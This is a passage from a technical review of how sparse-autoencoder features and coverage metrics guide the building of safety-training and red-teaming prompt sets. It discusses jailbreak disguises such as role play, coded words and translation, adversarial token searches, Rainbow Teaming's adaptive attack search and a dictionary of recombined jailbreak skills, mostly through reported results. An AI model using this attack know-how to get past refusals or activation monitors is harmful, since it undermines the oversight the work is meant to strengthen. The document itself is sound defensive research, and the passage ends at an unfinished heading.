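A rewriter changes the words of a request, so the feature check works well only if the target feature stays active when the wording changes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 50 versions of each text, each with just one word replaced by a synonym. Across five combinations of model and SAE, on average only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. But none of the individual features they tracked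 switched on or off.

Those results are consistent with each other, because features near the bottom of the list can drop out while the strongest ones stay. The team tracked the features with the highest activations to see whether a synonym could turn a feature off. A synonym would more easily turn off a target feature that barely activates on a direct request. Many of the features counted as covered in the FAC Synthesis experiments had only weak activations.

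Deliberate changes disrupted far more features. By automatically searching for the most disruptive replacement for a single token, the team could switch off about 90% of the tracked features. Yet a simple detector that read the model's activations directly missed at most 2.3 percentage points more of the harmful prompts than before. A feature can therefore switch off while the model still represents the prompt as harmful, so a failed feature check doesn't prove that a variant has lost its meaning. An ordinary rewriter doesn't search for such tokens, so 90% is much too pessimistic an estimate for role plays and stories.

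Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried larger changes. They compared the 20 most active features before and after a rewording, using the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of features in both lists}}{\text{number of features in at least one list}}$$

If the two lists of 20 share 14 features, they contain 26 different features, and $J$ is 14/26, or 0.54. The table gives the average over all layers for the SAEs in the study.

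| Model | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the dominant features from the biological sense of "culture" to the workplace sense. The reworded prompt could fail a feature check even though a human reader would see the same request.

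These numbers probably overstate the risk for prompt writers. Ladner and Althoff searched for rewordings that disrupted the features. A feature that leaves the top 20 may also still be active, and the Qwen Team's check only requires it to fire on at least one token. Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. In the GPT-2 experiments, 21% of the single-synonym swaps changed the model's next-token prediction, so the change in SAE features may have reflected a real change in the model.

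Other features respond to a concept in many forms. Templeton and colleagues found features that respond both to examples of a concept and to abstract discussion of it, such as insecure code and an essay about insecure code. When they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features in every language. A feature like this should still activate when a prompt changes from a plain question to a story or a lecture.

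The bridge is an easy case, though, because the team chose it for its clear meaning. They report that it is hard to measure how reliably features fire on text that matches their descriptions, partly because such text is hard to generate without bias. A feature's tolerance can also be uneven. Another of the team's features fires on a misspelt variable name in three programming languages and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. A description such as "errors" would not indicate that the feature stops firing when the misspelling moves from code to prose.

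The Qwen Team found a similar pattern across languages. Features they selected for toxicity in English also worked well in Russian and French but less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. If a rewriter uses translation as an attack style, the check will probably reject more variants in languages more distant from English.

The choice of layer may also matter. Li, Srinivas and colleagues found that their search disrupted more of a prompt's features in deeper layers. The Qwen Team check their prompts at layer 30 of 36.

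### Could the feature check discard the most useful variants?

A disguise often works by removing the words that reveal a request's intent, and those words may be what activates the feature. The check may therefore be more likely to discard variants that hide their intent better. Training would then lack the disguises that the model handles worst. This is an inference from experiments on related questions, because the Qwen Team's description of the check includes no pass rates by attack style.

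The effect on the finished set could be large. Suppose the rewriter produces 1,000 role plays and 1,000 coded questions, which use made-up words, and all of them keep their intent. If 90% of the role plays and 20% of the coded questions pass, coded questions fall from half of the variants to 18%. FAC Synthesis ranks its candidates by activation strength, so it could favour plain wording even more.

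The closest evidence comes from *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026). They trained a classifier to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones by the attention patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested its score on 100 harmful requests, both plain and in jailbreak wrappers. The wrappers raised the share of harmful answers from 5% to 27%. Among the wrapped requests, successful attacks tended to have lower scores than failed ones. A randomly chosen successful attack had a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one only 22% of the time.

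The score flagged 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones, at a threshold that also flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts. Keeping only the flagged prompts would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 27% to 11%.

The comparison with the feature check is loose. The classifier measures harm in general, whereas a target feature often concerns a subject, such as exams. A disguise may weaken the signal for harm but not the signal for the subject. The Qwen Team's threshold of zero is also much easier to pass. The wrappers can't fully explain the reversal, because Luo and colleagues also saw it among plain requests, although only five of those succeeded.

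Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, give a reason to expect fewer losses. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and measured the average difference between the activations of the two groups. If $r$ is this difference without role play and $\delta$ is the difference with it, the share that survives is essentially

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

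A value of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before in its original direction, and 0 means none is left in that direction. For example, if $r = (2, 0)$ and $\delta = (1.8, 0.5)$, then $\rho$ is 3.6/4 = 0.9. In three model families, when role play removed a refusal, the contrast stayed strong at the request's tokens and weakened only at the tokens where the answer begins. So a check that accepts a firing at any token could still pass these prompts, while a check of only the last token might not.

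However, their wrappers left the request itself visible. When a variant does this, the position of the disguise matters because Qwen3-8B's activations at a token depend only on the text up to that token. If a variant begins with the direct request word for word and adds its disguise afterwards, it passes the check whenever the direct request does. This is no longer guaranteed if the disguise comes first, because it can change the activations at the request, or if a rewriter rephrases the request.

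Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, in two Llama chat models. Successful attacks suppressed some heads in the early layers that normally contribute to refusal, while other heads in the middle layers stayed active or became more active. This suggests that the result of a feature check could depend on the layer, and layer 30 of Qwen3-8B is well past the middle.

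Measuring pass rates by attack style would answer much of the question. A team could take direct requests that pass the feature check, rewrite each one in every style, and confirm by hand that the intent is unchanged. They would then run the feature check without discarding any variants and record whether the target model complies. If successful and failed variants pass the check equally often within each style, the worry is unfounded. About 200 variants in each group would be enough to distinguish a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. Successful variants may be hard to collect, since Yin and colleagues obtained only 378 usable successes for one model and 176 for the other from about 10,000 attack samples.

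In the meantime, a developer could keep variants that fail the feature check if their direct request passed it and a person confirms the intent. By the Qwen Team's reasoning, these variants are less valuable because they don't exercise the internal direction that training is supposed to strengthen. But the model's activity on them may still contain information that training can use. Luo and colleagues used the same internal measurements to train a new classifier on attack outcomes. It ranked a successful wrapped attack above a failed one 93% of the time, and 87.5% of the time on kinds of wrapper it had not seen in training. A developer who tags the kept variants can train one model with them and one without, then compare the attack success rates on disguised requests.

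## What does feature coverage measure?

Once the prompts have passed their checks, a developer still has to judge whether the set as a whole is varied enough. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team measure this by feature coverage, the share of target features that a dataset $D$ activates:

$$\text{Cov}(D) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{f\in\mathcal{T}}\mathbb{1}\left[h_{i,f}=1 \text{ for at least one } i\in D\right]$$

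Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of target features, $|\mathcal{T}|$ is its size, and $h_{i,f}$ is 1 if feature $f$ fires on example $i$. Li and colleagues, whose method takes its name from "feature activation coverage" (FAC), divide by the relevant features in an anchor corpus instead:

$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{gen}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}$$

$F_{\text{gen}}$ and $F_{\text{anchor}}$ contain the relevant features that fire on at least one example in the generated data and in the anchor corpus.

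Suppose there are four target features: phone scams, doses of medicines, forged documents and cheating in exams. Set A contains one question about cheating in exams in three forms: asked plainly, placed in a school story, and put as a role play. Set B contains three plain questions:

- How do people get away with a forged sick note?
- How do people get away with a phone scam?
- How do people get away with cheating in exams?

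If each prompt activates only the feature for its own subject, set A covers one of four targets (25%) and set B covers three (75%).

Now suppose the anchor corpus activates the features for scams, medicines and forged documents, but not the one for exams. The FAC formula gives set B 100% because it activates three relevant features, as many as the anchor corpus, even though it never mentions medicines. The formula counts set B's exam feature although the anchor corpus doesn't activate it. Counting only the features that both datasets activate would give 67%. For the coverage percentages of their own data, Li and colleagues use a different denominator, the number of missing features.

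### Comparison with text, embeddings and categories

The simplest measures of diversity count words. Distinct-2 is the number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words divided by the total number of pairs. The three questions in set B contain 25 pairs, but they all start with the same six words, so only 14 are distinct and the score is 56%. If the three texts in set A never repeat a pair, they score 100%.

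The usual embedding measure is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings. Suppose each text's embedding has a 2 in the entry for its subject, a 1 in the entry for its form, and zeros elsewhere. Two prompts with the same subject and different forms then have a similarity of 4/5 and a distance of 0.2. Two prompts with different subjects and the same form have a similarity of 1/5 and a distance of 0.8. If the embedding model gave more weight to form than to subject, the second pair would be closer than the first.

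On a grid of risk categories and attack styles, set A fills three cells in the row for academic dishonesty. The sick note and the phone scam both count as fraud, so set B fills only two cells.

| Measure | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct word pairs | 100% | 56% |
| Average cosine distance | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Filled grid cells | 3 | 2 |
| Feature coverage | 25% | 75% |

Set A scores higher on word pairs and the grid, while set B scores higher on embeddings and features. A developer needs set B to find out which subjects a model handles badly, but only set A can show whether the model still refuses when the form of a prompt changes. Feature coverage is therefore much better for finding weak subjects than for testing refusals across different forms.

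Li and colleagues tested which measures of a dataset predict how well a toxicity classifier performs after training on it. Across their synthetic datasets, the correlation between FAC and performance was reported as 0.95 in the main text and about 0.93 in the appendix. Correlations were negative for the share of distinct words (−0.58), the share of distinct word pairs (−0.33) and variety in grammar (−0.66), and they were weak and inconsistent for embedding measures. Bigram entropy, which is higher when a text uses different word pairs more evenly, had a correlation of 0.57.

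### Evidence from toxicity detection

A correlation of 0.95 is very high, but the datasets came from different methods and differed in more than coverage. A method that writes realistic queries might score well on both coverage and detection without one causing the other. The correlations were lower for the other tasks: 0.85 for reward modelling, 0.72 for instruction following, and 0.88 and 0.79 for the two steering tasks, which had only five and seven missing features.

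Li and colleagues tested the effect of coverage more directly by writing data for 30%, 60%, 90% and 100% of the missing features. AUPRC rose at every step, from 45.6% at 30% coverage to 46.6% at 60% and 49.1% at 100%. Each feature had one example, so higher coverage also meant more data. They therefore repeated the experiment with 200 examples at every level. Performance still rose with coverage, and the extra examples at a given level added only a little. These results are stronger evidence that breadth itself helps than the correlation is, although the full gain in the first experiment was 3.5 points.

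In those experiments, the team trained only the classifier's final layer. For the main comparison, they also adapted the rest of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave each synthesis method the same number of examples. They tested the classifiers on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user queries. Of these, 7.33% are toxic, so a classifier that ranked the queries at random would have an AUPRC of about 7%.

| Training data | AUPRC |
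|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.97% |
| Synthetic data for underrepresented clusters of embeddings | 45.57% |
| Full human-labelled dataset | 49.59% |
| Synthetic data for randomly chosen SAE features | 50.61% |
| SynAlign, the best competing method | 58.83% |
| FAC Synthesis | 62.60% |

The lead over SynAlign, which matches synthetic data to a target distribution, is about as large as the variation between runs. The lead over randomly chosen features is much larger, at twelve points, so choosing the right features clearly matters. But a random feature may be irrelevant to toxicity, already present in the seed data, or both, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing relevant features from that of choosing missing ones. A set written for relevant features that the seed data already cover would be a better control.

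The data also helped other models. The team found missing features in Llama, used Llama to generate one synthetic dataset, and trained the final layer of classifiers from three model families on that dataset.

| Model | AUPRC before | AUPRC after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.0% | 49.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 27.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 51.4% | 68.2% |

Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the families share a feature space. A simpler explanation is that good examples of toxic queries help any classifier, whatever its features. Qwen2 also did better with data based on Llama's features than with data based on its own, by 1.6 to 5.1 points depending on the generator. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the data repairs a particular model's gaps. Llama's SAE may have had clearer features. If so, a developer could use a good public dictionary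 from another model, and the quality of the dictionary would matter more than which model's gaps it describes.

All of these scores measure how well the trained classifier detects toxic queries, which it doesn't have to answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply, so a higher AUPRC doesn't establish that a chat model would refuse more harmful requests or fewer harmless ones.

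### How much of the 99.74% is built in?

The Qwen Team compared three ways to cover their target features. When they sampled existing examples from WildJailbreak, coverage rose slowly as the sample grew, particularly once only rare targets were left. Having a model write safety-related data without any target features also left a substantial part of the targets uncovered. Feature-driven synthesis covered 99.74% of the targets with the same number of examples as the untargeted version.

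Much of this advantage follows from the procedure, because every prompt that passed the feature check covers at least one target by definition, whereas untargeted synthesis could cover a target only by accident. The 99.74% is close to the share of targets for which the generator wrote at least one passing prompt, plus any that happened to fire on prompts written for other targets.

The figure is still somewhat informative, because keeping only examples that activate the target features doesn't guarantee high coverage. Li and colleagues did the same and covered just 82% of the missing features for toxicity. In *Qwen-Scope*, prompts could activate nearly every target, which was uncertain beforehand because a judge had selected the targets by description. But the targets also include features that the seed data already activate. These are presumably easier to reach, so coverage of the missing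 features alone may be lower.

A fairer test would use features that played no part in writing the prompts. The team could write prompts for half of the target features and measure coverage on the other half, or measure it with a second SAE trained from a different random start. If the feature-driven set still covered more features than untargeted synthesis, that would be evidence that its prompts are more varied in general.

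### From neuron coverage to RACC

Software testers have long used a similar measure called code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs at least once during testing. Tests can't reveal a fault in code that never runs. In the late 2010s, researchers adapted the idea to neural networks as neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation passes a threshold on at least one test input. Variants count the neurons that rank among the most active on some input, or divide each neuron's activation range into sections and count how many the tests reach.

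In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues questioned whether neuron coverage is a meaningful measure for testing neural networks. The analogy with code coverage is loose, because a line of code that never runs is an obvious gap in testing, while a neuron that stays below a threshold may have nothing to do with any fault.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *RACC* that language models make the problem worse. Some variants require the activation range of every neuron over the whole training set, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Most neurons also have little to do with safety, so almost any new text can raise the score. In their results, the basic measure was already 0.99 or 1.00 on every ordinary set of harmful prompts, so a better set could hardly score higher.

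Their alternative, called representation-aware coverage criteria (RACC), dates from February 2026. It starts from a calibration set of about 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over the risk categories of interest. The team record the model's activations on these prompts in the middle layers and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. They keep 64 of these directions, or components. The score of prompt $x$ on component $j$ is

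$$f_j(x) = v_j^{\top}\left(h(x)-\mu_0\right)$$

where $h(x)$ is the activation, $\mu_0$ is the average activation on the calibration set and $v_j$ is the component. If the average is (1, 1), the component is (1, 0) and a prompt's activation is (7, 2), its score is 6, which passes the basic threshold of 5.

Six criteria then summarise a whole test set. Three measure individual components and three measure combinations, partly using 32 clusters formed from the calibration prompts.

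| Criterion | Share of |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Components that at least one prompt activates above a threshold |
| Top-k feature coverage | Components that are among the two strongest on at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Intensity levels reached, with ten levels for each component |
| Semantic cluster coverage | Clusters that contain at least one prompt |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Pairs of components that a single prompt activates together |
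| Cluster boundary coverage | Clusters with at least one prompt far from the centre |

The first criterion uses nearly the same calculation as the Qwen Team's coverage, with components in place of SAE features. A component has no text description, so a developer who finds one uncovered doesn't know what prompt to write.

Wei and colleagues think a good measure should rise when successful jailbreaks are added, but not when harmless prompts or rewordings of existing prompts are added. They tested whether measures behave this way on three chat models of about 7 billion parameters by adding different kinds of prompts to a set of harmful requests. The table shows the average increase in RACC's six criteria and in five neuron measures for prompts from two public safety benchmarks.

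| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | 5.8% | 8.8% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| Rewordings | 1.7% | 7.8% | 6.7% | 21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | 0.8% | 21.6% | 2.7% | 43.3% |
| Successful jailbreaks | 7.7% | 9.6% | 17.9% | 12.9% |

Neuron coverage rose most when the team added harmless prompts, the opposite of what they wanted. RACC followed the first two principles well, but the support for the third is weaker. For Vicuna-7B on SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised RACC's average by 7.63%, almost the same as the 7.62% increase from ordinary harmful prompts.

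The team also varied the number of risk categories while keeping the test set at 100 prompts. RACC's average rose by 21% from two categories to five, and by 52% from two to ten. The neuron measures barely changed (−4% and 1%). This is good evidence that RACC responds to the variety of subjects as well as to the number of prompts.

However, feature coverage can only detect subjects that resemble the calibration set. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated on two categories and tested on prompts from two. Coverage was 10% lower when only one category matched, and 25% lower when neither did, than when both matched. They count this as a strength because it shows that the measure tracks the concepts it was calibrated on. For a developer looking for unknown gaps, it is a drawback, and an anchor corpus has the same one.

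The second principle also limits what RACC can be used for. Measuring over-refusal requires harmless prompts, but adding them to a test set barely raises its RACC. If a developer selected every prompt using RACC, a model that refused everything would probably score well on the resulting test set.

### Ranking and pruning test prompts

Coverage can also help decide which prompts to run first. Wei and colleagues mixed useful harmful prompts with an equal number of rewordings and harmless instructions, grouped them into batches, and ranked the batches by how much each one added to coverage. After half the batches, the proportion of useful prompts on SorryBench was 75% with RACC's three single-component criteria and 25% with neuron coverage, which is worse than the 50% or so expected from choosing at random. The gap was smaller on ORBench, where all six RACC criteria averaged 67% and neuron coverage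 reached 38%.

In a second task, 70% of the candidates were failed attacks, and the aim was to find the successful ones early. Halfway through, RACC's three single-component criteria had found an average of 114 successful attacks in 38 categories, compared with 89 in 33 for neuron coverage. This could save a red team some work, but computing the coverage requires the model's activations, which aren't available through a chat interface.

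The Qwen Team use SAE features for a related purpose, finding benchmarks with redundant items. They record which features are active at the last token of each item and ask how quickly a random subset reaches all the features of the full benchmark. Their redundancy score is

$$\hat{R}(D) = \frac{\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n}{|F(D)|}$$

where $N$ is the number of items, $F(D)$ is the set of features that the benchmark activates, and $c_n$ is the average share of these features that $n$ random items activate. Suppose a benchmark has two items. If both activate features 1 and 2, one item already reaches everything, so $c_1 = c_2 = 1$ and the score is 2/2 = 1. If one activates features 1 and 2 and the other activates 1 and 3, then $c_1$ is 2/3, $c_2$ is 1, and the score is (5/3)/3, or 0.56.

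The team compared this score with one that takes much more computation and measures how well small subsets of a benchmark preserve the ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.85. Benchmark size could explain part of the correlation, since adding items that activate no new features raises the first score, and a large benchmark can lose many items before the ranking changes. But SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy, so size isn't the whole explanation.

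Features can also show how much two benchmarks overlap. About 63% of the features that the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K activates also appear in the harder benchmark MATH, while only 10% of MATH's features appear in GSM8K. The team suggests that a test suite containing MATH can safely omit GSM8K, but this is a strong claim because about 37% of GSM8K's features do not appear in MATH.

None of the 17 benchmarks tests safety, and pruning a red-teaming set this way could discard successful attacks. Ten adversarial variants of one request are likely to share many of the features for its subject, so some could look redundant even though the model may refuse nine and answer the tenth. It would be safer to prune direct requests by their features and then keep several attack styles for each remaining request.

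### When is breadth worth the effort?

Feature coverage gives every feature the same weight, but some gaps matter less because training on neighbouring subjects already fills them. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) measures this effect for activation probes, which are small classifiers that monitor a model's conversations by reading its activations. In that paper, "coverage" refers to kinds of conversation, such as medical notes or exchanges about everyday dilemmas, rather than SAE features.

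The study trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations to recognise high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. For each learning curve, it estimated the half-gain size, which is the number of examples that produces half of the total improvement. On Gemma 3 27B, the median half-gain size was 22 examples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, but 164 for instruction following.

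One possible explanation is that instruction following is harder to learn. Checkervarty tested this by training on conversations of the same kind as the test, a mixture of all kinds, and that mixture without the test's kind.

| | High-stakes situations | Harmful replies | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size with the same kind as the test | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| Mixed examples needed to match one of the same kind | About 1 | About 2 | About 5 |
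| Share of the mixture's gain without that kind | 95% | 90% | About two thirds |

A probe learned each concept about equally fast when trained on the right kind of data. The concepts differed in how well training on one kind of conversation worked for other kinds. For high-stakes situations, almost any kind worked, so generating many kinds was nearly redundant. For instruction following, training on one kind helped much less with the others. The concepts ranked in the same order on real conversations, so the generator probably isn't the cause.

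If safety features behave the same way, the value of adding prompts for a missing feature depends on which related features the data already cover. A feature for card fraud may need no prompts when the data contain plenty of bank fraud, while a feature for dangerous medical advice might need many. Coverage doesn't distinguish these cases, but a developer could test them by training on prompts for one group of features and measuring the effect on another. Results from probes only suggest what this test would find, because probing leaves the model unchanged and safety fine-tuning doesn't.

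### What binary coverage leaves out

Both coverage formulas record only whether a feature fires, so a weak activation counts as much as a strong one. This is why coverage in FAC Synthesis fell so sharply when Li and colleagues raised the firing threshold.

Coverage also doesn't measure how often a feature fires. A target feature counts as covered if it fires on one prompt out of 4,000, although that prompt would appear only once per pass through the training data. Ordinary features are therefore very easy to cover. The average feature is active at about one token in 1,300, so it would fire at about 120 tokens in a set of 4,000 prompts of 40 tokens each. Coverage is informative only for features that are much rarer than average in prompts, which is one reason to concentrate on missing features.

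To see whether these omissions matter, Li and colleagues weighted coverage by how often or how strongly each feature fires. AUPRC was 62.6% with the binary measure, 61.7% with frequency and 63.0% with strength. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. They conclude that which features the data cover matters more than how often or how strongly those features fire. Two other results suggest that frequency and strength still have some effect. The classifier improved as the number of examples per feature rose from one to five, though the gains got smaller. It also improved when the firing threshold was raised from 1 to 2, although the number of missing features hardly changed.

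The largest omission in feature coverage is combinations of features. A prompt set can cover forged documents with one prompt and cheating in exams with another, but have no prompt about forging a sick note to avoid an exam. A target set of 378 features has 71,253 possible pairs, so covering every pair would take far more prompts than covering every feature, and many pairs would make no sense as a request.

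Even coverage of pairs is difficult to measure. RACC's pairwise criterion was already 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B on the ordinary sets of harmful prompts, so adding better prompts couldn't raise it. The thresholds were the same for all three models, and Qwen's activations probably passed them too easily. Wei and colleagues also propose setting the thresholds from the calibration data, which should help.

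Coverage also doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The exam feature counts as covered even if it activates only on the pupil's question about hiding a phone, or only on the teacher's question. Computing coverage separately for harmful and harmless prompts would show which features are covered by only one kind, without any additional runs of the model.

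## Do more diverse prompts make safety training more robust?

In most experiments, models trained on more varied prompts resist more attacks. The evidence is strongest for mixing direct requests with disguised ones and weaker for adding ever more attack styles. Few studies rule out the simpler explanation that the varied set was also larger or contained better prompts.

Prompts can be diverse in topic, in attack style, or in how they combine styles. A developer who starts from a pupil's question about hiding a phone in an exam can add other topics, such as forged sick notes. They can also rewrite the same question in another attack style, such as a role play or a poem, or combine styles in one prompt, such as a role play whose characters speak in code. Features mostly supply new topics, while the rewriter supplies styles and their combinations.

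The results of training also need separate measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) may fall for the kinds of attack in the training data but stay high for new kinds. The over-refusal rate matters as well, because a model that refused everything would pass every attack test.

### Training on direct or adversarial prompts

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* tested the simplest kind of variety in 2024. The paper compares a Llama 2 base model fine-tuned on 300,000 general examples and 200,000 safety examples, with 50,000 from each of WildJailbreak's four types, to models trained without some of those types. In the table, the first three columns of results are ASRs and the last two are over-refusal rates. The DAN attacks come from outside WildJailbreak.

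| Safety data | Direct requests | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks | Harmless direct requests | Harmless adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| Direct only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Both, harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |

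A model trained only on direct requests refused nearly all harmful direct requests but still complied with more than half of the adversarial ones. A model trained only on adversarial requests still complied with 20.8% of the harmful direct ones. The amount of data can't easily explain this pattern, since each model was better at refusing the kind of request it had seen. The model trained on both kinds did well on both, but it may also have had twice as many safety examples.

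Without harmless examples in training, the ASR on DAN attacks rose from 14.0% to 36.7%, although the model refused WildJailbreak's own attacks even more reliably. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on harmful prompts in WildJailbreak's style learns to refuse the style, so it fails on DAN, whose templates look different. Adding harmless prompts in the same style would make the model learn to judge the request itself, which is more useful against attacks in a new style. The smaller training set may also have contributed.

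*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a nearly opposite result for another kind of defence, which leaves most of the model unchanged and learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained on plain harmful requests alone, and 96.6% when human-written jailbreaks and automatically optimised attack strings were added. Human-written jailbreaks alone gave the best result, 98.3%. Over-refusal stayed between 10% and 11.5% in all versions.

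The two results are easier to reconcile if variety matters most while a model is still learning to refuse. Llama 2's base model had to learn to refuse almost from scratch. Adjusting attention heads can only make more use of what a model has already learned, and plain requests may be enough to find the heads involved. The result for *AttentionSwitch* is therefore weak evidence of how many styles ordinary safety fine-tuning needs.

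### Testing again with a new search

A low ASR on saved test prompts can overstate how well a model resists an attacker who adapts. In 2024, Samvelyan and colleagues, who developed the Rainbow Teaming grid of risks and styles, measured ASR both on saved prompts and against an adaptive attack. They filled 15 grids with attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B, for a total of 1,500 prompts. A larger Llama model wrote refusals for 1,200 of them, and the team fine-tuned the 7B model on these prompts and refusals.

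On the other 300 prompts, the ASR fell from 92% to 0.3%, or one successful attack, as judged by GPT-4. These prompts came from new runs of the search but used the same ten risk categories and ten styles. The team then repeated the search against the fine-tuned model, and after 2,000 rounds, 39% of the prompts in the new grid succeeded. The training made attacks much harder to find, but a persistent attacker could still find many without using any new styles.

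The team also tried the PAIR attack method on requests from another benchmark, and its ASR fell from 14% to 0%. This is some evidence of robustness to a new attack method, although PAIR was already fairly weak against this model. Scores for mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point, and the helpfulness score assigned by a reward model dropped from 0.518 to 0.513. The team didn't report how often the model refused harmless requests.

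These results don't show that the grid's variety was responsible, because the team didn't train a comparison model on 1,200 equally effective prompts in one or two styles. Such a model might have done nearly as well on PAIR.

### A dictionary of attack skills

Attackers keep inventing jailbreaks, so any list of styles goes out of date. Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) hypothesize in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from older ones. If they are right, developers can prepare for future attacks by training models on many combinations of known skills.

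*Adversarial Déjà Vu* draws on 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated pipeline compared each original request with its jailbroken version and extracted the skills the attacker had used, giving each a name and a definition. This produced 16,901 skills, according to the paper's project page. Many are variations of one another. For example, two well-known attack methods both use an academic setting to make a request look like research.

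The next step compresses this long list with sparse dictionary learning, a technique related to the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It represents each skill $s$ as a weighted sum of a few dictionary entries $d_j$:

$$s \approx \sum_j w_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } w_j = 0$$

For example, if a new attack presents a request as a hospital's software test, its description might combine an entry for appeals to authority with one for requests for program code. The finished dictionary has about 397 entries, which the team call primitives. Language models wrote a readable description of each. The page gives a compression ratio of about 35 to 1, so roughly 14,000 of the extracted skills must have gone into the dictionary.

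To test the hypothesis, the team built the dictionary only from attacks published before 15 August 2024, then checked whether it could explain the skills in later attacks. Explaining each new skill took five to seven primitives on average. As the team added more of the earlier attacks, the quality of the explanations rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that later attacks contain less and less that is new.

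This supports the hypothesis, but less strongly than it may appear. The later attacks come from a period of only about three months, and their creators had read many of the earlier papers. A dictionary of 397 entries also allows about 80 billion sets of five, so some set will come fairly close to almost any description of a trick. The levelling off could mean attackers are running out of ideas, or that the method for scoring explanations has reached its limit.

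An explanation written afterwards also doesn't protect a model, so the more important test is whether training on old skills makes a model refuse new attacks. The team's training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), selects several primitives and has a language model rewrite a harmful request using all of them. One example combines a request for executable code with a story that appeals to authority. The model trains on many such combinations instead of copies of particular published attacks.

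Dabas and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B this way. They report that ASCoT substantially improved robustness to unseen attacks, including attacks spread over several messages, while over-refusal stayed low. Their best open model also resisted most families of attack better than OpenAI's o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model from 2025, at a similar over-refusal rate. Both trained models are small and several generations old, so the comparison is better evidence about the training data than about the safety of today's models.

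Most surprisingly, training on single prompts that combine several skills apparently helps against attacks spread over several messages. The team suggest that defending against complex attacks requires training on combinations of more skills, and that a model trained on one skill at a time will still fail when an attacker uses several together.

Their strongest claim is that covering more skills, not just adding more data, is the key to resisting new attacks. This matters for anyone with a fixed budget, because the 397 primitives form 78,606 pairs and more than ten million sets of three. Nobody can train on all of them, so the method depends on the model generalizing from a small sample.

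### How the skill dictionary differs from an SAE's dictionary

Both kinds of dictionary have entries with short descriptions, and both describe a complicated object as a sum of a few simpler parts. An SAE's entries describe the activations of one model, whereas Dabas and colleagues learned theirs from attack texts, so their entries can describe attacks on any model.

The skill dictionary can therefore show which published techniques are missing from a training set, but not which concepts a model has learned or which ones its safety data never activate. An attack that asks about phone scams in an unusual way, for instance, may be new to the dictionary but activate familiar features. A prompt about a subject that no safety example mentions may use a technique already in the dictionary.

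The two would work well together, because the 397 described primitives could serve as the list of attack styles that the Qwen Team's method needs. With at least 378 target features, one prompt for each pair of feature and primitive would come to about 150,000 prompts. The team's 4,000 synthetic examples would cover less than 3% of those pairs, even without counting prompts that combine two skills.

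The size of the skill dictionary also suggests that WildTeaming divided its tactics too finely, into 5,688 groups. Nearly 17,000 skills reduced to about 400, so the number of distinct techniques is probably closer to hundreds than thousands. The two collections have different sources, though, and ordinary users may try techniques that never appear in research papers.

### Variety with a fixed number of prompts

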